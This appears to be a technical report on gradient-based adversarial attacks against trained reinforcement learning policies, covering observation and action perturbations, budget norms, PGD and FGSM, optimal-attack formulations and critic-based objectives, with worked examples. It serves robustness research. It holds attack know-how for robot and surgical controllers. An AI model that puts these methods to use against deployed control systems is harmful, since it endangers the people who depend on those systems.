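# Gradient Search for the Lowest-Reward Trajectories of a Reinforcement Learning Policy under a Perturbation Budget

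## The agent, its reward and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the agent's current input into an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

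An adversarial attack on a trained policy makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the numbers that go into the network or come out of it, so that the policy collects much less reward. The network's weights stay the same. The policy under attack is called the victim policy. Finding the most damaging changes of a given size is a search problem, and the usual tool for it is the gradient, which gives how fast the outcome rises or falls with each number the attacker may change.

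### One control step

The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot 75 cm tall that has to walk forwards, is a common test case. The simulator holds the true state, which includes the position and velocity of every body part. The policy receives an observation of 105 numbers: 13 for positions and angles, 14 for velocities and 78 for contact forces. (Older releases, documented by Gym, pass 111.) The observation omits the torso's x and y coordinates, although the simulator uses x to compute the reward, so the policy receives only part of the state even without an attacker.

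At each step, the policy uses those 105 numbers to compute eight torques, one for each hinge in the legs, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies the torques for 0.05 seconds, then returns the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 point for keeping the torso between 0.2 and 1.0 metres off the ground, plus the robot's forward speed, minus half the sum of the squared torques, minus a small penalty for hard contact. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, but ends immediately if the torso leaves that height range.

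This loop is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the policy has no memory, a perturbation at step 40 can therefore affect later steps only by changing the state at step 41.

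### Return, V and Q

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field's vocabulary, notes that practitioners blur the discounted and undiscounted sums, often aiming for a high undiscounted score while using a discount to estimate values. Attack papers do the same, so the score in a results table may not be exactly the quantity that the attack lowered.

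Two functions forecast the return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The two are linked by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right],$$

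where $s'$ is the state that follows.

Q therefore predicts rewards over the whole future, and it can differ sharply from the next reward. Suppose a violent push from Ant's hind legs gains a lot of speed in one step but leaves the torso tipping over. The immediate reward is high, but Q is low because the episode is about to end and the robot will lose the rewards from the remaining steps.

Q is therefore useful to an attacker who wants to find the action with the worst consequences without simulating them all. But Q is defined as if the policy runs undisturbed after the first action, so when an attacker uses it at every step, its predictions leave out the attacker's own later interference. In practice, Q is also approximated by a second neural network fitted to experience, so it can be wrong.

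### Where a perturbation can enter

An observation attack adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the agent's observation. The policy chooses its action from the altered observation, $a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t)$, while the environment still transitions from the true state $s_t$. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that such an attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards, so any loss of reward comes from the agent choosing a poor action.

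The perturbation represents worst-case sensor error. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The coordinates are slightly off, so the car hits a wall even though the route would be safe from the reported position.

An action attack leaves the observation unchanged and adds $\delta_t$ to the policy's output, so the environment receives $a_t + \delta_t$. The interference occurs in the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) interpret the limit on $\delta_t$ as either the energy needed to influence an actuator or the amount of interference that would go unnoticed. In *Characterizing Attacks on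 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) suggest that an attacker could plausibly gain access through, for example, malicious hardware inside the actuator or a weak Bluetooth link between controller and motor. Their taxonomy also includes attacks on the environment's dynamics, such as changing a road surface or shifting a mass inside a robot, but these are a separate subject.

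In an action attack on Ant, the attacker can choose any combination of eight torques within the limit. In an observation attack, the attacker can cause only the actions that the victim's network outputs for some nearby input, and has to search over 105 numbers to find that input.

In most papers, a "state attack" changes only the agent's observation, although the name sounds as if the attacker had moved the robot. Lee and colleagues write of attacks on the "state space" in this sense, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists observation perturbations under "Attacks Perturbing the State Space". Zhang and colleagues named their framework the state-adversarial MDP, though they state that the true state does not change. This usage probably comes from notation. OpenAI's guide notes that the field often writes $s$ for state where $o$ for observation would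 be correct.

### Measuring a perturbation

Three measures of size are common. Take a perturbation of two joint torques, $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$.

- The $\ell_1$ norm adds the absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest absolute value: 0.4.

A limit of 0.45 allows this perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but not in the other two. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker change every number a little, whereas an $\ell_1$ limit also lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one or two numbers. The same limit allows perturbations of different sizes in different norms, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm. For example, if each of Ant's 105 observation numbers may move by $\epsilon$, the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{105}$, a little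 over ten times $\epsilon$.

A per-step budget limits the perturbation at each step and is usually written $b$ for actions and $\epsilon$ for observations. Some attacks instead have a total budget for a sequence of steps.

### Gradient steps under a limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search inside such a limit. Let $f(\delta)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to lower, for instance Q after a perturbation of the action. One step is

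$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta - \eta \nabla f(\delta)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla f$, steps against it with step size $\eta$, and then uses the projection $\Pi$ to move the result to the nearest point within the budget.

If the attacker starts from no perturbation, with a gradient of $(-3, 4)$ and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives the perturbation $(0.3, -0.4)$. Its $\ell_2$ length is 0.5, so under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, projection halves it to $(0.15, -0.2)$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, projection clips each number separately and gives $(0.25, -0.25)$. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

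The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the whole job in one move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers. It keeps only the sign of each slope and spends the full $\ell_\infty$ budget in every coordinate:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(0)\big).$$

The original has a plus sign because it raises a classifier's error instead of lowering a value. In the example, this version moves in one step to $(0.25, -0.25)$, and it would do the same if the slopes were $(-0.001, 900)$.

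FGSM works despite its simplicity because small changes to many inputs add up. For a linear function of $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, FGSM shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$ while changing no input by more than $\epsilon$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. FGSM is exactly optimal for a linear function, but a neural network is nonlinear, so its gradient can change away from the starting point. PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, which justifies the extra computation.

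Neither FGSM nor PGD is guaranteed to find the worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested PGD on image classifiers by starting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar levels of error, which suggests that gradient methods would struggle to find anything much worse. That result is for a single decision by a classifier and doesn't automatically carry over to a reward summed over a thousand steps. PGD and FGSM still remain the default observation attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark library for attacks and defences, includes both, and its standard PGD setting is ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$.

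### What the attacker knows

The search needs a gradient, and whether the attacker can compute one depends on their access to the victim network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can differentiate through it. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden. Xiao and colleagues subdivide black-box attacks by whether the attacker knows the architecture and whether they can query the network by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

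An attacker can use queries to estimate a gradient by nudging each input number up and down in turn and recording the difference in output. This takes $2n$ queries for $n$ inputs, or 210 for one of Ant's observations and tens of thousands for a stack of video frames. An attacker who cannot query the victim usually attacks a substitute network and hopes that the perturbation also works on the victim. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built their substitute models from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour per victim, plus practice in a matching environment. Their perturbations beat every rival attack with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions.

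"White-box" means that the attacker knows the network, but not necessarily the environment. Lee and colleagues list access to the training environment as a separate requirement, because planning several steps ahead requires simulating them.

### From image classifiers to policies

The first attacks on trained policies, in 2017, used FGSM from image classification almost unchanged. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) treated the policy's preferred action as the correct label of an image and perturbed the screen to push the network away from it. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Storing the image with the usual 8 bits per pixel erases a change that small. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the attack on one Pong policy drew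 a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also lowered scores, but by less.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently reached a similar result on Pong, where FGSM did damage at far lower perturbation levels than random noise. Huang and colleagues presented their work as the first of its kind at test time, but Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, say the first were Behzadan and Munir, who attacked game-playing networks the same year.

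The borrowed recipe doesn't account for how one error affects later steps. A classifier handles each image separately, so a wrong label does no further damage, but a policy's action changes the next state, and therefore the next observation and action. If a perturbation at step 40 tips Ant over, the robot loses the remaining 960 steps and at least 960 points of upright bonus, even if the torque that caused the fall looked ordinary. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) documents the same build-up on real hardware. In 620 experiments on two surgical subtasks, performed on phantoms, attacks cut the success rate by 61% on average, as small actions grew into large, unsafe ones through the control loop.

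An attack can also change an action without reducing the victim's reward. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song found that they have only three distinct effects, so an attack can change the policy's choice without changing how the paddle moves. The harm from a corrupted observation depends on where the agent is. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge, where heavy corruption is fatal halfway across even though the agent could recover from it in open country.

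Counting changed actions is therefore a poor measure of an attack. The natural measure is the victim's return over the whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), compared with its return without an attack. This comparison needs care when attacks change the length of episodes. Fan and colleagues, who score attacks by the safety violations they cause, note that an attack can do more harm but end the episode so early that the total number of violations falls.

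## The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker wants the victim's return over the whole episode to be as low as possible, so the attack is a minimisation problem. The unknowns are the perturbations $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{T-1}$, one for each of the episode's $T$ steps. For an action attack, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t+\delta_t)\right]$$

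subject to

$$a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,\, a_t+\delta_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le b.$$

For an observation attack, the perturbation moves inside the policy:

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t)\right]$$

subject to

$$a_t = \pi(o_t+\delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,\, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon.$$

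Here $o_t$ is the observation that the true state $s_t$ produces, $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment or the policy.

### What the constraints mean

Because of the dynamics constraint, $s_{t+1} \sim P$, the attacker can't choose the states directly. To make Ant tip over at step 41, the attacker must find perturbations at step 40 and earlier that lead the simulator to that state.

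Under the policy constraint, the victim keeps responding as it did before the attack. After a push, the policy receives an observation of the new posture and outputs torques that may restore the robot's balance. An attacker who plans several steps ahead must account for those corrections.

Without the budget constraint, an action attacker could replace the policy's output. Zhang and colleagues write the limit for observations as a set $B(s)$, which contains every state that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$. For example, it might contain all positions within a GPS receiver's error. By convention, the set is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the true state, typically in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The same paper notes that defences built on diffusion models, a type of image generator,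 can withstand attacks inside such a ball even when $\epsilon$ is large, so a small ball doesn't cover everything a defender might face.

Some attacks need further constraints. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks video-based agents that use a learned world model, also keeps every altered pixel between 0 and 255. *CIVA* notes that the reward is not differentiable through the environment, a difficulty all gradient attacks share. It therefore minimises a differentiable surrogate for the return, such as the victim's own value estimate.

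### Per-step and total budgets

With a per-step budget $b$, the attacker can use the full $b$ at every step, regardless of earlier perturbations. Under a total budget $B$, each perturbation leaves less for later steps, so the attacker has to work out when a perturbation will do the most harm.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a single $\ell_2$ budget for the whole episode:

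$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is far away. A total budget lets the attacker reserve more of the perturbation for the frames that matter most.

*ACReL* (2021) shows what such an attacker does in a grid that contains lava, where the adversary alters the probabilities of the agent's moves. In one episode, the adversary uses its whole budget at the start and pushes the agent into the lava. In another, the early push fails, and the agent continues undisturbed because the adversary has no budget left. In a third, the adversary saves part of its budget. It raises the probability of moving towards the goal, which seems to help the agent, then uses the remaining budget when the route passes close to the lava.

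The realistic budget depends on what restrains the attacker. An alarm that checks each sensor reading separately corresponds to a per-step budget, and a transmitter with one battery charge corresponds to a total budget. For natural faults, *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) argues against assuming the worst everywhere at once, and limits the number of deviations instead. If each of 100 steps independently has a 5% chance of a fault, the paper's bound gives at least a 95% chance that no more than 11 steps are faulty. The paper also simulates a shop that orders stock for 100 days and sometimes faces a rush of customers. Ordering policies that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes came close to the best achievable result, while policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

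A perturbation usually contains several numbers, so a total budget has to measure size within each step and then combine the steps. The mixed norm does both:

$$\|\Delta\|_{p,q} = \Big(\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_p^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \Delta = (\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots).$$

Take the perturbations $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $(0, 1.2)$ at two successive steps. With $p = 2$, their lengths are 0.5 and 1.2.

- With $q = 1$, the lengths add up to 1.7.
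- With $q = 2$, the result is the square root of 0.25 + 1.44, which is 1.3.
- With $q = \infty$, only the larger length counts, which gives 1.2.

A mixed-norm budget with $q = \infty$ is therefore an ordinary per-step budget. Kumar and colleagues use $p = q = 2$. Lee and colleagues, who use mixed norms for attacks planned over a window of steps, put the subscript for the within-step norm first in their main text, as this report does, but second in their supplement.

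To compare an attacker who has a per-step budget $b$ with one who has a total budget $B$, Lee and colleagues set $b = B/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the window. This conversion is right for $q = 1$, where the sizes of the perturbations add up. For $q = 2$, $H$ perturbations of size $b$ have a combined norm of $b\sqrt{H}$, so an even split allows $B/\sqrt{H}$ at each step. With a window of 5 steps and a total budget of 3, the per-step budget is 0.6 for $q = 1$ and about 1.34 for $q = 2$, so whether two attacks have equal budgets depends on the norm.

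### An example with three perturbations

Consider a system whose state is a single number. The victim's policy outputs $-0.5s$, the environment adds this to the state, and the attacker adds $\delta$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.5\,s_t + \delta_t = 0.5\,s_t + \delta_t.$$

The state starts at 1, and the victim's reward at each of steps 1, 2 and 3 is the negative square of the state. Without an attack, the states are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the return is −(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156), or about −0.33.

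Suppose the attacker now has a total budget of 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm across steps. If the attacker uses it all on the first perturbation, the states are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and the return falls to −2.95. With three perturbations of one third each, the states are about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.71, and the return falls only to −1.76.

With a total budget of 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the attacker can apply three perturbations of about 0.58, since their squares add up to 1. This even split gives a return of −3.70. The attacker's best plan is about (0.73, 0.59, 0.33), which produces states of about 1.23, 1.21 and 0.94 and a return of −3.86.

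| Total budget of 1 | All at the first step | Even split | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ across steps | −2.95 | −1.76 | −2.95 |
| $\ell_2$ across steps | −2.95 | −3.70 | −3.86 |

An early perturbation does more damage than a late one, because half of it carries over to each following state. Under the $\ell_1$ budget, the attacker can trade perturbation between steps one for one, so the whole budget goes to the first step. The squared loss reinforces this, since one large deviation increases the victim's loss more than several small ones. The loss is a convex function of the perturbations, so it reaches its maximum over the $\ell_1$ ball at a corner, where only one step is perturbed.

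A small perturbation at an unused step uses almost none of the $\ell_2$ budget. Reducing the first perturbation from 1 to 0.995 leaves enough budget for a perturbation of 0.1 at the second step. The best plan therefore perturbs all three steps, though it still perturbs the early ones more.

For the same victim and environment, the norm determines whether the attacker does better to concentrate the budget or spread it, and affects how much planning the allocation helps. Compared with an even split, the best plan takes another 1.19 points from the victim under $\ell_1$ but only 0.17 under $\ell_2$. The $\ell_1$ norm itself favours short bursts, although their timing may still reveal a weak moment in the victim's behaviour.

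An $\ell_1$ budget doesn't always favour concentrating the attack, because the best split also depends on the reward. If the victim can lose at most 1 point per step, spending the whole budget on the first perturbation gives −1.70, while two perturbations of 0.5 give −2.25, so spreading does more damage. An $\ell_2$ budget doesn't always favour spreading either. For policies that add random noise to their observations, Kumar and colleagues construct a worst-case environment in which the strongest adversary spends its whole budget at the first step.

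### Fixed sequences and feedback

In the example, the attacker can choose all three numbers before the episode begins. Control theorists call such a fixed sequence open-loop. A feedback (closed-loop) adversary instead uses a rule $\delta_t = \nu_t(s_t)$ to choose each perturbation based on the current state. The best feedback adversary is at least as strong as the best fixed sequence, because a rule can produce any fixed sequence regardless of the state.

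A fixed sequence of perturbations and a feedback rule reach the same minimum if the environment and the policy are deterministic and the attacker knows the starting state. The attacker can run the feedback rule once in an exact simulator, record the perturbations and replay them in the real episode, where the same states will occur. This works because, as *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) explains, every state in a deterministic control problem is a function of the starting state and the time. The three-step example meets these conditions. Ant doesn't quite meet them because its simulator slightly randomises the starting pose. Many trained policies also sample their actions at random.

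When the environment is random, a feedback attacker can do much more damage than one that commits to its perturbations in advance. Suppose the state jumps to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the attacker then adds a number between −1 and 1, and the victim loses the square of the result. A feedback attacker sees the jump and pushes the state further from zero, to +2 or −2, so the return is always −4. An attacker that must commit before the jump does best by choosing either 1 or −1. Half the time the state ends at +2 or −2 and the return is −4, and half the time it ends at zero and the return is 0, so the average return is −2.

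Mannor and colleagues looked for the best controller when an opponent may make a limited number of changes to the environment. If the opponent must commit to its changes in advance, the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. An opponent that can react is stronger but can be easier to plan against, because the planner can solve the problem backwards from the last step, one step at a time. Commitment ties together the opponent's choices for all possible futures, so the planner can't solve for them separately.

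Many attacks fall between a fixed sequence and full feedback: the attacker plans a sequence of perturbations, applies only the first, and plans again from the resulting state. The look-ahead attack of Lee and colleagues works this way, partly to correct for differences between the simulated and the real trajectory. Replanning uses new information as it arrives, but each plan is still computed as if the attacker won't react later. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) explains that ignoring later reactions in this way makes the corresponding control method suboptimal in random environments.

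The random jump shows why. Suppose the attacker has one unit of budget in total and can use it before or after the jump. Using it before is guaranteed to lower the return by 2 points. A replanning attacker calculates that waiting would lower the return by only 1 point, from −1 to −2, so it uses the budget early. A feedback adversary takes into account that it will see where the state lands, and calculates that waiting would lower the return by 3 points, from −1 to −4, so it waits.

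### The attacker's own decision process

Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker sees a state and picks a perturbation, and the victim and the environment then produce the next state. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward. This is a Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the best feedback adversary.

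Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set out this process for observation attacks:

- The states are the true states of the victim's environment.
- The attacker's possible actions in state $s$ are all the states $\bar s$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, any of which the attacker may show to the victim.
- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$.
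- The attacker's expected reward is $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s)\, r(s,a)$.

Standard theory then applies. An optimal attack exists, and the attacker gains nothing by randomising or by remembering earlier states. Zhang and colleagues express the same result as an equation for $\tilde V(s)$, the victim's value under the strongest attack:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\bar s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s') \,\big].$$

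To solve the equation, the attacker starts from any guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly updates it by computing the right-hand side for every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds bring the error below 1% of its initial size.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an environment of three states and two actions. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. It earns 1 point at every step, which is worth 100 points with $\gamma = 0.99$. An attacker who can report any state can reduce this value to 0 by reporting the second state when the victim is in the first, and the first state otherwise, so that the victim always chooses wrongly. A policy that picks actions at random earns half as much as the best policy does without an attacker, but the attacker can't lower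 its value because it ignores its observations.

These results assume that the attacker sees the true state, even though the victim doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also consider only adversaries whose perturbation depends on the current state alone, by a rule that doesn't change over time, and they leave other adversaries to future work. Russo and Proutiere assume finitely many states and actions. An attacker who knows the policy, the dynamics and the rewards can then solve the process exactly, while one without that knowledge has to learn an attack by reinforcement learning.

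McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the construction to action attacks and to combinations of attacks. They divide each time step into four moments, at which the attacker may alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward. The attacker's state records what has already happened within the step. Just before altering the action, for example, it consists of the true state, the observation that the victim received and the action that the victim chose. Four moves now make up one time step, so the discount factor for each move is $\gamma^{1/4}$. To study action attacks alone, one allows no changes at the other three moments. If the victim also acts deterministically on the true state, the equation reduces to

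$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le b} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s, \pi(s)+\delta) + \gamma \tilde V(s') \,\big].$$

McMahan and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this enlarged process is an optimal attack, and that the attacker can compute one in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker can't alter them. Their main construction assumes a victim without memory. If the victim has a finite memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory. This matters for agents like those in *CIVA*, which carry information from earlier video frames in a recurrent state.

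McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks on a 10-by-10 grid with lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the victim earned 3 points over 20 steps. The best observation attack tricked the victim into stepping into lava, which reduced its score to −100. The best action attack forced it into the lava and reduced the score to −160.

"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of the environment's description, which includes the number of states. The computation is manageable for a grid of 100 cells, but dividing each of Ant's 105 observation numbers into just 10 levels would give $10^{105}$ combinations. The theorems define the worst case for such a robot but don't provide a practical way to compute it.

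### The remaining budget as part of the state

In all three formulations, the perturbations available to the attacker depend on the current situation and not on how much perturbation it has already used. Under a total budget, they depend on both. Two episodes can reach the same posture at step 40 with different amounts of budget left, and the best next perturbation may differ between them, so the attacker can no longer choose it from the posture alone.

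The remedy is to add the remaining budget $c$ to the attacker's state. For an action attack with $q = 1$ and an undiscounted return, the lowest value from step $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(s,c) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le c} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s, \pi(s)+\delta) + V_{t+1}(s',\, c - \|\delta\|) \,\big].$$

The subscript $t$ is needed because, in an episode of fixed length, the value also depends on the number of steps left. The attacker works backwards from the end of the episode, where $V_T = 0$. With $q = 2$, the budget remaining after a perturbation $\delta$ is $\sqrt{c^2 - \|\delta\|^2}$, rather than $c - \|\delta\|$ as with $q = 1$. For example, if the budget is 1 and the first perturbation has size 0.73, an $\ell_2$ budget leaves 0.68 and an $\ell_1$ budget leaves 0.27.

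Mannor and colleagues use this device to limit the number of deviations. At each step, their algorithm compares the value of leaving the environment alone, with $d$ deviations available, against the value of deviating now and continuing with $d-1$. The computation grows in proportion to the total number of deviations allowed. When deviations can vary in size, Mannor and colleagues divide the budget into discrete levels and obtain an approximate solution.

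The same problem arises when the agent must keep a total, such as the harm it causes over an episode, within a limit. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that policies based on the original state alone can then be suboptimal, and adds the remaining budget to the state. It also warns that enlarging the state changes what an adversary can react to, so the limits on the adversary need to be restated for the enlarged problem.

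### Why gradient search can miss the minimum

For systems as large as Ant, attackers use gradient search instead of exact methods. Gradient descent is dependable when the function it minimises is convex, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The norm budgets define convex sets of perturbations, but the return is generally not a convex function of the perturbations.

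A neural policy makes the return an especially complicated function of the perturbations. The first perturbation changes the next state, which changes the action the network outputs, which changes the state after that. After three steps, the network has been applied several times to states that its own earlier actions helped produce, and each layer makes the relationship more nonlinear. The return also jumps when a slightly larger push makes Ant fall and ends the episode early.

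Even the three-step example is non-convex, although its policy and dynamics are linear. With a per-step budget of 1, three perturbations of +1 produce states of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and a return of −8.83, the true minimum. Three perturbations of −1 are partly offset by the positive starting state, so they produce states of −0.5, −1.25 and −1.625 and a return of only −4.45. Every small change the budget allows from there raises the return, so a gradient search that starts nearby stops at about half the possible loss.

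Proofs that gradient search converges don't remove this problem. The theorem that Lee and colleagues apply to their attacks guarantees only that the search ends close to some local minimum. It also requires a smooth objective and independent random errors in the gradient, and they acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a particular neural network meets these conditions.

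## Choosing each perturbation separately

Gradient search needs a gradient, and the environment usually doesn't supply one. In an observation attack, the effect of a perturbation on the next reward is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \delta}.$$

An attacker with the victim's weights can compute the second factor, which measures how the action responds to the observation. The first depends on the environment. An Atari emulator adds whole points to the score, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a physical robot has no formula to differentiate. Ant's reward has a simple formula, but it includes the forward speed, which comes from a physics engine that simulates feet striking the ground and slipping. For rewards further in the future, the derivative also includes a factor for the dynamics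 at every step in between.

Attackers therefore minimise a differentiable surrogate objective $L$ at each time step:

$$\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon} L(\delta_t).$$

An attack is myopic if it chooses $\delta_t$ without planning the later perturbations. Some surrogates measure only how far the victim's action moves, while others estimate how much the new action will reduce the victim's reward. In most of the papers below, the policy observes the full state, so $s$ stands for both the state and the clean observation from here on.

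### Preferred and worst actions

The oldest surrogate is for victims that choose from a short list of actions. If $a^*$ is the action that the policy prefers at the clean observation, the attacker lowers its probability:

$$L(\delta) = \log \pi(a^* \mid s+\delta).$$

Huang and colleagues used this objective. Its weakness is that the victim's second choice may be nearly as good as its first. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −5, an attack can meet the objective by moving the victim from the first action to the second, which lowers its expected return by only 0.1.

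Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, made this objection and aimed at the worst action instead. With $a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$, their objective is

$$L(\delta) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s+\delta).$$

If the victim computes Q-values instead of probabilities, a softmax function converts them to probabilities. The attacker computes the gradient once, tries several random distances along it, and keeps the candidate whose resulting action has the lowest Q in the true state. Checking the resulting action matters because a victim that always takes its most probable action doesn't change its behaviour when the worst action's probability rises from 1% to 30% but another action still has 40%.

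With continuous actions there is no list to search, so the attacker minimises Q directly:

$$L(\delta) = Q\big(s, \pi(s+\delta)\big).$$

This is the critic attack, or MinQ, where "critic" means a learned value network. It suits victims trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy and a Q network together.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested their attacks on two small tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They scaled the states to lie between 0 and 1, set $\ell_2$ budgets, and plotted the return as a fraction of the unattacked return. The worst-action attack did the most damage. The second most damaging attack used no gradient. It drew random perturbations and kept the one whose action had the lowest Q. This did more damage than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, so in these tasks a good objective mattered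 more than a gradient. Random search is easier with the handful of numbers that describe a cart and pole than with thousands of pixels. A simpler agent that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network was more robust to all the attacks.

### Why the critic gets the true state

MinQ perturbs the policy's input but gives the critic the true state $s$. This matches the environment, which responds to the true state. The expression $Q(s+\delta, \pi(s+\delta))$ would instead give the value of actually being in state $s+\delta$ and taking the policy's action there.

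The two can point in opposite directions. In the three-step example, the victim is in state 1 and follows the policy $-0.5s$. If we count only the next reward, then $Q(s,a) = -(s+a)^2$, and the reward without an attack is −0.25. Suppose the attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.3.

- With the true state in the critic, the best perturbation is −0.3. The victim sees 0.7, corrects by only 0.35, and earns −0.42.
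- With the false state in the critic, the best perturbation appears to be +0.3, because a state of 1.3 is worse than a state of 1. The attacker expects a reward of −0.42. But the victim now corrects by 0.65 from a true state of 1, and earns −0.12.

The second attack has helped the victim. Pattanaik and colleagues made this mistake in the gradient of their DDPG attack, although they then ranked the candidates by their Q-values in the true state. Zhang and colleagues pointed out the error and found that correcting the gradient made the attack more successful. The corrected gradient is still the standard form. For example, in their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues backpropagate the critic's gradient through the policy while holding the critic's state input fixed.

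Many victim policies have no Q network for the attacker to use. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, learns the state value $V$ but not Q. Some attackers minimise $V(s+\delta)$ instead. This makes a similar mistake, because it searches for an observation with a low estimated value rather than one that leads the policy to take a bad action.

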